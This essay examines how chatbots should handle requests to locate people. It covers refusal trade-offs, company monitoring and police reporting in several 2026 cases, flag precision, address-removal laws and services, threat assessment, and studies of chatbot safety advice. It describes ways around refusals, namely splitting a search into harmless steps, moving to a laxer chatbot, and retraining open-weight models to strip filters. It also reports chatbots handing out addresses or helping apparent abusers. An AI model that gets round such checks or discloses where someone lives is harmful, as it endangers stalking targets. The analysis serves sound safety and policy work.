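Five people could send a chatbot the same request, word for word, giving a woman's full name and asking where she lives. One might be the former partner she fled. Another might be the woman herself, checking whether her new address has appeared online. The others might be a process server delivering court papers, a journalist, and a brother who lost touch with her years ago.

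Asking users why they want to find someone helps less than it seems to. The man who killed Rebecca Schaeffer gave the detective agency a false reason, and an honest person may give a clumsy explanation that sounds suspicious. OpenAI's specification bars the model from asking users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse, though the model should decline to help anyone who reveals an illegal purpose. In Sherman's test, however, ChatGPT offered to help work out whether his reason for wanting an address was "appropriate and legal", which seems to conflict with that rule.

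The journalist and the process server could, in principle, prove their professions. Anthropic already lets security and biology professionals apply for access with adjusted safeguards, and a company could do the same for people who trace others for a living. But credentials don't guarantee good motives. The Indiana officer who ran personal searches on Clearview had a legitimate account. The brother has no credentials, and a violent relative looking for a woman who escaped the family could truthfully describe himself the same way.

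A refusal meant to protect the woman also stops her from finding out what strangers can see. But a chatbot that gave her address to everyone who claimed to be her would also give it to a stalker who lied. The chatbot could instead explain which kinds of sites publish addresses and how to ask them to remove one. That requires naming at least some of the brokers, which Sherman criticised Gemini for doing. A stalker gains little from such a list, since a search engine provides it too, but a victim needs it to remove her details. The criticism of Gemini is therefore much weaker than the criticism of Grok, which provided actual addresses.

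### Refusing, helping in part or passing on a message

A chatbot asked to find someone could refuse, explain in general terms where such information is held, or direct the user to an intermediary who contacts the person and lets them decide whether to respond.

| Who is asking | Refusal | General explanation | Intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent former partner | Has to search another way | May search a little faster | Can at most have a message passed on |
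| The woman herself | Doesn't learn what is exposed | Can find and remove her details | A victims' organisation may help with removal |
| Process server | Uses professional tracing services | Learns little that is new | A court can allow delivery by other means |
| Journalist | Investigates by hand | Saves some time | Can reach her through an employer or lawyer |
| Brother | May give up | May find her against her wishes | Reaches her only if she agrees |

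An intermediary works best for the brother. The Salvation Army's family tracing service, for example, looks for missing relatives and passes on their contact details only with their consent. If the brother is harmless, he faces a delay and perhaps some disappointment. If he is dangerous, she learns that he is looking for her without him learning where she is. An intermediary is less useful to the process server, because people who expect court papers may not agree to be contacted.

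Refusing has costs as well as benefits, and a rough calculation shows when the benefits are larger. Refusing does more good than disclosing the address when

p × u × H > (1 − p) × v × B

Here p is the share of requests that come from dangerous people, H is the average harm when a dangerous person gets the address, and B is the average benefit when an honest person gets it. The share of dangerous people who could not have found the address elsewhere is u, and the same share for honest people is v.

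Suppose, with invented numbers, that one request in 1,000 is dangerous, that the harm from helping a dangerous user is 10,000 times the benefit of helping a legitimate one, and that a fifth of each group depends on the chatbot to find the person. If that benefit counts as 1, refusing prevents an average of 2 in harm per request and loses 0.2 in benefit, a ratio of ten to one. If only 2% of dangerous users depended on the chatbot, the harm prevented and the benefit lost would be about equal. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, but the share of dangerous users who depend on the chatbot is probably highest when the target has gone into hiding.

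The calculation also leaves out the fact that the person asking gets the benefit, while the person being looked for suffers the harm and has no say in the conversation. Daniel Paleka, who worked on the deanonymization experiments with Lermen, told CyberScoop that AI should not generally limit its users, but made an exception here because another person's freedom is at stake.

Refusing too much is also an error, and OpenAI's specification treats it as one. Under the specification, a model fails if it declines to give the mayor's office number or a list of estate agents in a town, just as it fails if it gives out a private phone number. People who get pointless refusals may switch to a less careful product. An office number or work email gives most honest users what they need, so a chatbot can decline to provide home addresses without inconveniencing many of them.

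### Where refusals stop working

A refusal depends on the model recognising what a request is for. Finding a person usually takes a series of small tasks, such as reading a page, summarising it and comparing it with another. Each looks harmless by itself, and the harm comes from combining them. A company is more likely to notice the pattern if it examines whole conversations instead of filtering one message at a time, but it can't see what the same person does with other companies' tools.

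One company's refusals also can't stop someone from asking a less careful company's chatbot. A person whom ChatGPT refused in December 2025 could have asked Grok instead. Refusals mainly stop people who ask one well-known chatbot and give up when it declines. Some of them may be acting on impulse and reconsider, but how many is unknown.

Anyone with enough skill can also build their own system. Lin, Pi and colleagues, in *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*, found that Claude and ChatGPT's research feature often refused to compile a profile of a named person, while the researchers' own software produced detailed ones. They tested it only on their own team members and gave no refusal rates.

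Users can run open-weight models themselves, so no provider handles their requests. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* bans using a family of health models that developers can adapt, or models derived from them, to track or monitor people without consent. Developers can train an open-weight model to refuse such requests, but users can retrain it and remove any filters or search restrictions. In practice, Google could enforce its ban only against people whose misuse had already been discovered.

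## Monitoring of accounts and reports to the police

A company that runs a model on its own servers can see how people use it, but the developer of a downloadable model cannot. Account monitoring is a provider's review of how customers use its service, and it can lead to a ban or a report to the police. It can catch misuse that the model did not refuse, because a reviewer can read a series of requests together and see what the user wrote about the person they were looking for. It can also identify people who never ask a chatbot to find anyone but tell it what they are planning.

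### From an automated flag to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company monitors accounts. Software scans conversations for signs that a user is breaking the rules. Some of it sorts text into categories, some analyses its meaning, and some detects copies of known files. A trained reviewer then reads the flagged material together with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour, and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on. OpenAI also closes a banned user's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones, and users can appeal.

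Only a small share of cases are investigated further. In those cases, staff rate the risk against set criteria and can consult mental health and behavioural experts. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". "Credible" presumably refers to whether the user intends the harm and could carry it out, and "imminent" to how soon it could happen. OpenAI says a user need not mention a target, a weapon or a date to meet this test.

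In 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring users who threatened suicide to the police, out of respect for their privacy. ChatGPT directs these users to crisis lines instead, and OpenAI may alert a teenager's parents if their accounts are linked.

Anthropic has published less about its procedure. Its consumer privacy policy changed on 8 July 2026, and ConductAtlas reproduces the old and new wording. The old version allowed disclosure if Anthropic thought it necessary to protect anyone's health and safety. The new one allows it if the company believes in good faith that disclosure is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property. Neither version requires the harm to be imminent.

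Companies have separate rules for when the police approach them. OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic normally require legal process, such as a warrant or subpoena, except in emergencies.

| Company | Situation | Stated threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company decides to report a user | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
| OpenAI | Police ask for data without legal process | Emergency with a danger of death or serious physical injury |
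| Anthropic | The company decides to share data | Reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or property, among other grounds |
| Anthropic | Police ask for data without legal process | Emergency that may lead to imminent physical harm or death |
| Meta | The company decides to share data | Reasonably necessary to prevent death, among other grounds |

The wording for Meta comes from ConductAtlas. The broad clauses are permissions, so they are weak evidence of how often a company uses them. Anthropic's clause also does not cover content that the company handles for business customers, whose own agreements apply.

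### The Florida man who threatened his former girlfriend

In March 2026 a 21-year-old woman in Florida ended a six-month relationship with a 25-year-old man by telephone because she was afraid of how he would react in person. She blocked him, but he kept contacting her from numbers generated by apps. He also began writing to ChatGPT about the break-up.

Over about two months, his messages to the chatbot went from jealousy and hopes of a reunion to rape, murder and suicide, IT之家 reported, based on USA Today's coverage. He wrote that he would kill her by the end of the month. He planned to wait outside her gym with flowers and shoot her and then himself if she refused to take him back, according to 爱范儿's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese account that draws on the Palm Beach Post. He later threatened her family too, and told ChatGPT that she did not know about any of this.

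OpenAI's software flagged the conversations, its reviewers read them, and the company sent them to the FBI as an emergency disclosure. The FBI passed them to the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office about six days before the arrest. Officers went to check that the woman was safe and learned that she had kept screenshots of harassing messages from anonymous numbers. Detectives compared these with the chat records, found details that pointed to the same man, and arrested him on 29 May.

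He faced up to 25 years in prison for written threats to kill or injure, aggravated stalking and unlawful use of a communications device. He pleaded guilty to all three charges on 13 August. According to court records cited in *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026), the judge gave him eight years' probation, including two with an ankle monitor, and withheld adjudication, so he has no felony conviction. He must attend a programme for violent partners, have a mental health evaluation, keep away from weapons and have no contact with the woman.

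OpenAI's report probably made a difference, because it alerted the police to a plan that the target apparently had not heard of. Her screenshots also mattered, because they showed that she existed and that the user was already harassing her, which the chats alone could not prove. It is unknown whether he would have attacked her. He told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer said he owned none.

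The published accounts do not give the date when the software first flagged him. OpenAI could have acted within days of the first threat or taken most of the two months, and the length of that delay matters a great deal because he had set himself a deadline.

### The account OpenAI closed before Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in an attack that included a school. The company faced the same decision as it does when a user threatens one person, although a school shooting is not targeting in the sense used so far.

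OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Ann O'Leary (2026), its vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that software had detected the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers had considered telling the police. They decided against it because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning". 爱范儿 reports that about a dozen staff took part in the review.

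The reviewers may have been right by the standard OpenAI used at the time, since an attack eight months away is not imminent. But the attacks in the Secret Service's study could take months or years to develop, so requiring imminence will exclude many people at the stage when intervention is easiest. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would now refer the same account.

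The ban also accomplished little. The attacker had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public, despite having a system to detect banned users who return. A ban may even make matters worse if the account was the only place anyone could see the person's plans. A banned user can also move to another company, whose reviewers don't know about the first company's concerns.

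Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, according to Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. The minister later said that the company would apply its new standards to past cases, but an OpenAI spokesperson did not specifically confirm this when BetaKit asked, according to its article *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

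In September, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). To win, the province may have to show that a police visit in mid-2025 would have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting the following February, which will be difficult.

### The woman who used Claude as a diary

*Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) describes the arrest report in the third case, also from Florida. Early on 26 September 2026, a 30-year-old woman allegedly wrote to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that she was going to "shoot up" the local sheriff's office immediately. About 20 hours later she wrote that she had bought a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, reviewers judged them serious and the company told the police,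 who arrested her at home before the end of the month.

The police charged her with making written threats, which carries up to 15 years in prison. The sheriff told the local station WINK News that she had described Claude as something like a diary. Anthropic had not confirmed its part in the case by 5 October, according to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026).

The decision to report her is easy to defend from the messages alone, because they named a place, a time and a weapon. The criminal charge is harder to defend if she never meant anyone to read them. Florida's law covers threats that a person sends or posts "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". WINK News (2022) asked three legal experts about the law after the same sheriff's office arrested a child under it, and all three said it was poorly written and lacked elements that protect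 constitutional rights. The office had already arrested more than 50 other children under the law since 2016.

A court may now have to decide whether a message to a chatbot counts as one that another person could view, since ordinarily no human reads such messages. If another person could view her message only because Anthropic monitors conversations, the monitoring would have helped make a private message a crime.

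### Why nearly all automated flags are wrong

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has a billion users and 1,000 of them are planning violence. Software flags 90% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 0.01% of everybody else. The share of its alerts that are right is

precision = (1,000 × 0.9) / (1,000 × 0.9 + 999,999,000 × 0.0001)

That is 900 true alerts and about 100,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is right, even though the software clears 99.99% of harmless users. There are so many more harmless users than planners that even a tiny error rate produces mostly false alerts. A face search of a huge gallery returns strangers for the same reason. Catching all 1,000 planners would raise the share of correct alerts only from 0.9% to 1%, while cutting false alerts by 90% would raise it to about 8%.

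The example favors the software because it assumes that everyone planning violence writes about it. If only 300 did, the software would produce 270 true alerts and the same 100,000 false ones.

About nine people could read all these alerts in a year, at ten minutes each. Judging them well is harder. The table shows how many true and false alerts would reach the police if reviewers passed on different shares of each.

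| True alerts passed on | False alerts passed on | Reports to the police | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 10,720 | 7% |
| 80% | 1% | 1,720 | 42% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 820 | 88% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 460 | 98% |

Reviewers who keep 80% of the true alerts have to discard more than 99% of the false ones for at least half of their reports to be right. With the stricter review in the last row, the police would receive hardly any mistaken reports, but the company would fail to report 450 people it had flagged who were planning violence.

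### What reviewers can and cannot judge

Most false alerts presumably come from novelists, students, people making jokes and angry people who will calm down. To tell these from real threats, a reviewer needs the whole conversation. A named target, a place where the target will be and a date all make a threat more worrying, and so do steps outside the conversation, such as buying a weapon or following someone. The Florida man's messages had nearly all of these. The Secret Service's findings on threats suggest that angry words alone are weak evidence.

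A reviewer cannot check whether the woman in a story is real or whether the gun exists, but the police can. In the Florida case, they confirmed the threat with evidence from a visit to the target. So a company does not need to be certain before it reports a user if the police begin by checking on the person at risk. If they begin by arresting the user, a mistaken report does far more damage, so the threshold for reporting should be higher.

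Outsiders cannot tell how well real reviewers do. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans in the first half of the year. About 11% of appeals succeeded, up from 3% in the previous six months, when Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans from 52,000 appeals. But these figures cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic does not offer its products, so they give little information about mistakes in cases involving violence.

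OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026, up from 10 in the previous six months. OpenAI handed over data in only one of those 10. These figures count requests that police made to the company. Neither company's page shows how often the company reported planned violence to the police, or how many of those reports the police found justified.

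Both companies do publish such counts for child abuse material. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the American clearing house in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic made 15,079. American law requires these reports, and many of them come from matching a file against known images, which takes much less judgement than deciding whether a man's threats against his former girlfriend are serious.

### Objections to monitoring and reporting

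The most general objection to monitoring is that it intrudes on privacy. Software scans the conversations of everyone who uses the service, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong, and an employee may read the ones it flags. Anthropic's policy allows the company to use flagged conversations to improve its models even if the user has opted out of training. Companies can limit the intrusion by restricting who sees the text, as OpenAI says it does, but a user who has told a chatbot about an illness or an affair may reasonably object that anyone can read it.

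Another objection is that some people in distress will stop confiding in a chatbot if they learn that it may report them. Those who have violent thoughts and want help controlling them have the most reason to stay silent. 爱范儿 raises this worry about self-censorship, though nobody seems to have measured the effect. About 560,000 people a week send ChatGPT messages that may indicate mania or psychosis. If the software wrongly flagged even one in a hundred of them, it would produce about 5,600 false alerts a week.

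Dangerous people may also learn from these cases to be careful. An attacker who has read about the Florida arrests can say nothing to the chatbot, or use an open-weight model that no company monitors. Monitoring probably works best on people who act on impulse or who, like the man in Florida, badly want to talk.

Of the objections to monitoring accounts and reporting users, the one about how police use chat records has the clearest evidence. Police decide what a reported conversation means, and under a law as loose as Florida's they can treat a sentence as a felony even if the writer had no plan. The records can also omit one side of the conversation, as the Florida man's did by leaving out ChatGPT's replies.

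### What therapists have to do

Therapists have faced this conflict for half a century. A patient at the University of California, Berkeley, told a therapist that he intended to kill a particular young woman. The therapist notified the campus police, who questioned the patient and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who has good reason to think a patient will seriously harm an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person, even if that means breaching confidentiality. Many other states have adopted some version of this duty, though some only allow therapists to act and don't require it.

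The main argument for treating chatbot companies like therapists is that the person threatened is in the same danger whoever learns of the threat. A company that has read a specific plan to kill a named woman has less excuse than a therapist for staying silent, because it never promised its user the confidentiality a therapist promises a patient, and it has no treatment to protect.

Caution is also warranted because a therapist knows the patient, can ask what a remark meant and can often calm the person down, while a reviewer has only a transcript from a stranger. Therapists see only a few dozen people each, so the same error rate would produce far fewer false alarms for them.

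Evidence from therapy gives some support to the worry that reporting would discourage people from disclosing violent thoughts. In a 2014 study comparing American states, the economist Griffin Edwards estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn of dangerous patients had raised homicides by about 5%, possibly because patients hid their thoughts or therapists avoided dangerous patients. This is only one study, and chatbot users may behave differently, but it suggests that a strict duty to warn can cause deaths as well as prevent them.

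The therapist's duty includes warning the target, a step that the companies' published policies do not describe. A company would often have to identify the target first, perhaps from a first name and the name of a gym, which is the kind of search it trains its models to refuse. Going through the police is safer, as long as they pass the warning on. Companies could more easily adopt therapists' usual practice of explaining the limits of confidentiality at the start, instead of leaving chatbot users to look for them in a policy.

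### What the law requires

American law mostly lets companies decide whether to report a user to the police. The Stored Communications Act allows a provider to disclose a user's data voluntarily in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, but does not require it to. AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures* (2026) likewise describes chatbot companies as having no clear duty to report planned violence. It cites a Wall Street Journal report from May that OpenAI employees had raised alarms about the company's failures to report.

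The Logic reported that Canadian ministers warned in February that they would impose changes through two planned bills, on privacy and online harms, if OpenAI did not act quickly. The legal clinic CIPPIC objected that restricting who can use chatbots would not settle what a company must do when its systems detect alarming behaviour.

The European Union comes closest to a general duty to report. Its Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to tell the authorities promptly if they learn of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. But Anthropic says the act covers only certain features of its chatbot, so a private conversation like those in the Florida cases may fall outside it.

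## Making people harder to find and protecting those at risk

Account monitoring cannot catch an attacker who buys an address from a people-search site and tells nobody. Removing the address from such sites works against every search tool at once, including chatbots that repeat what data brokers publish, as Grok did. Removal does little against a former partner who already knows the address. Against other attackers, its effect depends on how completely the address disappears and for how long.

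### How a home address reaches a people-search site

Buying a home, opening an account or dealing with a public office usually creates a record that includes an address. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, says people-search sites gather such details from public records, commercial suppliers and social media. Sherman writes that companies copy or digitise the records, link them to a particular person and offer the result for sale online, usually for a few dollars and rarely with a serious check on the buyer.

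Records are difficult to link because they contain old addresses and different spellings of the same name. Software has to determine which records belong to the same person, and it can split one person's records across several profiles or merge two people's records into one.

When someone asks a people-search site to remove their profile, the site deletes only its own copy. The public office still has the original record, and the site's suppliers and competitors still have their copies. The person's address can reappear with the site's next update, perhaps in a new profile under a slightly different name. Moving house also creates new records. Sites can stop profiles from reappearing with a suppression list of people they must not show, but they then have to keep some information about everyone who asked to be removed.

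### What removal services achieve

Several companies will send removal requests on a customer's behalf, for about $20 to $250 a year. For *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services*, He, Snyder and colleagues (2025) paid for 71 people in the United States to use one of four such services, and collected the results after a month. On average, the services succeeded in removing 48.2% of the records they found. Participants recognised only 41.1% of the records as their own, and many of the others apparently belonged to people with similar names or birth dates. Customers who see a long list of deletions may therefore be less protected than they think.

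The companies also cover different brokers. He and colleagues found only ten brokers covered by all ten services they studied. Nearly four-fifths of the participants were students, who have had less time than older people to accumulate records, so the results may not hold for a judge who has owned a house for decades.

*People-Search Site Removal Services Largely Ineffective* (Schneier, 2024) quotes the main findings of an earlier Consumer Reports study of 32 volunteers. Researchers found 332 instances of personal information about the 28 volunteers who would use paid removal services. After four months, all 28 still appeared on some of the 13 sites in the study. The services removed about 35% of the entries, compared with about 70% when staff sent the requests by hand, which they did for only four people.

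Even 70% leaves most people exposed to a persistent searcher. If a person appears on n sites and each removal succeeds with probability d, independently of the others, the chance that the person disappears from all of them is

dⁿ

With 13 sites and a 70% success rate at each, the chance of removing every profile is about 1%, and on average about four profiles remain. Even a 95% success rate gives only about an even chance of removing them all. The true chances are probably somewhat better, because some sites share owners and suppliers, so their removals tend to succeed or fail together.

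Partial removal still stops some people. A searcher who tries one site at random and gives up would fail 70% of the time in this example. But an AI agent can check all 13 sites with no extra effort from its user, so partial removal is less useful than it was when people searched by hand.

There is little evidence on how soon deleted records reappear. A researcher on the *Consumer Reports* study wrote on a privacy forum that profiles do reappear, but that most stayed deleted during the months the team monitored them. The team did not check later because it lacked time and money.

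### Laws that restrict the sale of addresses

| Law | Whom it protects | What stays available |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's Privacy Protection Act (US, 1994) | Anyone in a state's driver or vehicle records | Addresses from every other kind of record |
| Daniel's Law (New Jersey, 2020) | Judges, prosecutors, police officers and their families | Addresses on sites that the person has not notified |
| Federal judicial privacy law (US, 2022) | Federal judges and their families | State judges' addresses |
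| Delete Act (California, 2023) | California residents | Public records, and data held by unregistered brokers |
| General Data Protection Regulation (EU, in force since 2018) | People in the EU | Some official registers, and journalism |

Congress passed the Driver's Privacy Protection Act partly in response to Rebecca Schaeffer's murder. State motor vehicle departments may release personal details only for listed purposes, such as court cases and insurance, and people can sue anyone who misuses the records. The Supreme Court upheld the act in 2000. The law cut off the source that Schaeffer's killer had used, but Amy Boyer's killer bought her details from a broker five years after it passed.

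New Jersey passed Daniel's Law after a lawyer went to a federal judge's home in 2020 and killed her son. The law requires websites to take down a protected person's address and phone number within ten business days of receiving a notice. Websites that don't comply are liable for actual damages, with a minimum of $1,000 per violation, so a company that ignored notices from 10,000 people could owe at least $10 million.

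Atlas Data Privacy Corporation, which sues on behalf of protected people, told the court in its *Comment On The Third Circuit's Request To Answer Certified Questions* (2025) that more than 150 cases under the law were pending. The defendants include a property website and a legal publisher (*Brief of Defendants-Appellants in Response to Brief of Amicus Curiae*, 2026). Many of them argue that the law violates their right to free speech.

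The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court hearing that challenge, asked New Jersey's highest court whether a website has to be at fault to be liable. On 12 August 2026 the state court answered that it does not for actual damages, according to Klein Moynihan Turco, a law firm that advises companies on such claims. This makes it easier for judges and police officers to win, but it may also endanger the law. The firm reported that the Third Circuit had already said liability without fault might be unconstitutional however leniently it reviewed the law. Clark Hill's *New Jersey Supreme Court Holds Daniel’s Law Contains No Mens Rea Requirement* (2026) explains that the Third Circuit still had to rule on the constitutional question when the state court answered.

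The federal law of December 2022 gives federal judges a similar right. Data brokers may not sell the judges' home addresses, and others who receive a written request must take the information down within 72 hours, with an exception for news reporting. The law does not cover state judges, who hear most criminal cases and nearly all divorces.

After the Minnesota shootings in June 2025, some states removed legislators' home addresses from official websites. That autumn, Senator Ron Wyden tried to extend protection against data brokers to all Americans or, failing that, to state officials and survivors of domestic violence. Senator Ted Cruz blocked both proposals, saying the broader one could interfere with police work such as tracking sex offenders.

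Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, by contrast, a company needs a legal ground to publish someone's address, and the person can object or ask for its erasure. Protection also depends on national rules for official registers. German residents in danger can ask the registration office to block the release of their address, while Sweden treats much of the information in its registers as public and lets websites that publish it claim the constitutional protection given to the press.

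### California's single deletion request

California's Delete Act lets people send data brokers one deletion request instead of hundreds. Before that, few people used their right to request deletion. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026) reports that about a quarter of the state's registered brokers had received no deletion requests, according to their latest disclosures. Some brokers had also made it hard to request deletion. *California's Privacy Delete Button* (Jackson, 2026) reports that journalists found 35 brokers whose deletion pages contained code to keep them out of Google's results.

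The Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) opened in January 2026, and brokers had to start processing its requests on 1 August. A resident enters details such as a name, email address and telephone number, which the system immediately turns into a scrambled code. Brokers scramble their own records in the same way and compare the codes, so they learn who made a request only if they already hold that person's data. They must check for new requests at least every 45 days and keep suppression lists. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit puts the penalty at $200 a day for each ignored request. At that rate, 1,000 ignored requests would cost a broker $6 million in 30 days.

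More than 550,000 people had signed up for DROP by early October, according to the *DROP FAQ* (2026) from CalPrivacy, California's privacy agency. Of these, 99% had had information deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by at least 100. By late November, DROP had more than 600,000 users, about 1.5% of the state's population, with an average of more than 200 deletions each (Smalley, 2026, *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*).

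These numbers are impressive for a system that had been processing requests for less than four months, but brokers report the results themselves. The agency also counts deletions of all kinds, and most may involve advertising data that no stalker would see. The law exempts information from public records, where many people-search sites get home addresses. A user could therefore receive 200 deletions and still have their home address on sale. Searching a sample of users' names before and after their requests would show how often this happens.

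The platform also reaches only registered brokers. According to He and colleagues, in 2024 about 72% of the brokers that removal services covered were not registered in California or any of the three other states that kept a register. Some may not have been legally required to register.

A separate law will strengthen Californians' right to have other businesses delete their data. From January 2027, businesses will also have to delete data they obtained from somebody else, which they could previously keep. They may keep a suppression list so that the data stay deleted, according to CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026).

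### Objections from the press and defenders of open records

American courts rarely allow a government to punish someone for publishing true information obtained lawfully, such as an address copied from a public record. The Supreme Court has also treated the sale of data as speech. In 2025 a federal court struck down West Virginia's version of Daniel's Law on free-speech grounds.

Journalists sometimes have good reason to look up addresses. One reporter in New Jersey discovered that a city's police director lived about two hours' drive from the city. When he raised this, he received a notice under Daniel's Law and sued for the right to publish the exact address. New Jersey's highest court ruled against him in June 2025, reasoning that he could name the director's town without publishing the street address. For most stories, the town seems to be enough for readers. But reporters need the full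 address to check the story, so a law that closed the underlying records would do much more damage to reporting than one that limits publication.

Property records also let buyers confirm who owns a house and let the public see what officials own. Data brokers argue that they only republish what anyone can already read. Sherman replies that reading a paper record takes a visit to the right office, while a stalker can buy the online version from anywhere. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in 1989, when it let the FBI withhold compiled criminal records even though the individual entries were public at courthouses.

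Governments could meet much of this objection by changing how people search the records. If an online property register accepted an address but not a name, a buyer could still check who owns a house, but a stalker could not look up someone's address by name. Reporters checking what an official owns could no longer do so by name online, but the office could still offer those searches in person, where staff can ask questions. This would help only if the government also stopped selling the register in bulk, since brokers could use it to rebuild the index of names.

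Laws that protect judges and police officers but leave out stalking victims are also hard to justify, since stalking victims are far more numerous and have no guards. Narrow laws may be easier to defend in court because they restrict less speech. That is a reason to draft a broader law carefully, but it does not mean officials need the protection more.

### Threat assessment in police units and workplaces

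While hiding an address makes a target harder to find, threat assessment tries to identify the would-be attacker and intervene before an attack. Los Angeles police set up a specialist unit in 1990, after Schaeffer's murder. In Britain, the Fixated Threat Assessment Centre has brought police officers and National Health Service staff together since 2006 to deal with people fixated on politicians and the royal family. Large employers often have teams of security, personnel and legal staff, advised by a psychologist.

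Assessors look at changes in behaviour more than at personality. The forensic psychologist Reid Meloy and colleagues described eight warning behaviours in 2012:

- planning or preparing an attack;
- a preoccupation that damages the person's work and relationships;
- identifying with earlier attackers or with a warrior role;
- violence that is new for that person and unrelated to the target;
- a sudden increase in activity around the target;
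- telling somebody else about the intention;
- signs that the person sees no alternative to violence;
- a direct threat.

A team usually starts by asking people who know the person what has changed, then judges how serious the concern is. Its plan might include treatment, help with a debt or a lost job, a court order, removal of firearms or a warning to the target. A workplace team might change the parking space and shifts of an employee with a violent former partner, and similar changes could help someone in Boyer's position. The team reviews the case whenever circumstances change, for example after a court hearing. Confronting the person too forcefully can make things worse, so teams sometimes have someone the person trusts stay in contact.

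The evidence that this prevents violence is suggestive but weak. In a 2014 study of 100 people whom the British centre had rated as a moderate or high concern, 86 had a psychotic illness and 57 entered hospital after the centre stepped in. The centre later reduced about four-fifths of the cases to its lowest level of concern. But the staff who managed the cases also rated them, and the study had no comparison group.

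A trial in Virginia randomly assigned 40 schools to use threat assessment or wait. In schools that used it, students who made threats were more likely to get counselling and less likely to receive a long suspension. The trial shows that the method changes how adults respond to threats, but not whether it prevents attacks. A small study compared nine German school attackers with 16 students who had worried staff but never attacked, and found several of the warning behaviours Meloy described much more often among the attackers. Unlike the Secret Service's project, this study had a comparison group, but 25 people are too few to estimate risk precisely.

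A 2019 study found that English police officers' risk gradings, based on a standard domestic abuse questionnaire, did little better than chance at predicting which victims would be abused again. Specialist teams may do better because they have more time and information than an officer at the scene.

A trial that counted attacks would have to be very large. Suppose one in 1,000 people referred to such a unit would attack, and good management halved that rate. The trial would then need about 47,000 people in each group, by the formula for the size of an uplift study. Researchers would also have to leave half of the participants unmanaged, which no ethics board would accept.

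### People without bodyguards

Few stalking victims have a specialist team on their case, but most American states offer an address confidentiality programme, which gives survivors an official substitute address and forwards their mail. This keeps their new address out of many of the records that data brokers copy, so there is less to delete later. The programme works best for people who join before or soon after they move. It cannot help if the abuser learns the location through a child's school, a shared account or a tracking tag.

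Many survivors look for advice online. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) collected 385 questions about partner abuse from research papers and online forums. They put a sample of 193 to two general models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and to Ruth and Aimee, two chatbots designed for survivors. Experts rated 268 answers to questions that did not appear to come from abusers.

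The experts found a fault in 86% of the answers, and about 60% left out an important safety warning. Some advice was useless, such as telling somebody whose phone already contained spyware to use software that hides their internet address. Five answers suggested jamming or faking satellite navigation signals. The two survivor chatbots were no better than the two general ones. All four also helped with some questions that seemed to come from abusers, and the survivor chatbots answered about two-thirds of these questions.

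Prakash and colleagues also asked 114 survivors to rate answers. Most felt at least somewhat confident about following the advice, and their ratings were no higher for the answers that experts considered faultless. Only 22 answers were faultless, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, the result suggests that people cannot easily tell safe advice from unsafe advice by reading it. Participants mentioned a fear of making the abuser angrier 72 times in their comments. One wrote that getting a separate phone plan could start an argument about why she wanted it.

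In *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (July 2026), Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues compared more of the places where people look for help. They drew 2,797 questions from a stalking forum on Reddit, examined Google results and forum replies, and put 50 of the questions to three general chatbots and two built for survivors.

| Source of advice | Answers checked by experts | Complete and correct | Contained damaging advice |
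|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages found through Google | 236 relevant pages | 7.8% | 17.3% |
| Reddit discussions | 30 relevant threads | 0% | 13.3% |
| Chatbots | 250 answers | 16.8% | 19.6% |

The figures for damaging advice are too close to rank the sources. The Reddit figure represents only four of 30 threads, and the researchers left irrelevant pages and threads out of the check but kept every chatbot answer. The general chatbots were much better than websites at giving steps that a person could follow, which is useful if the steps are safe but makes unsafe advice more dangerous. Questions about data brokers were among the hardest to answer through Google, which found a relevant page for only 64% of them, compared with 91% of all questions.

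Both experiments used models that are more than a year old and gave each one a single question with no follow-up. Newer models may do better, and a survivor in a real conversation could explain more. Neither study measured what happened to anyone who followed the advice.

### Why correct advice can endanger someone

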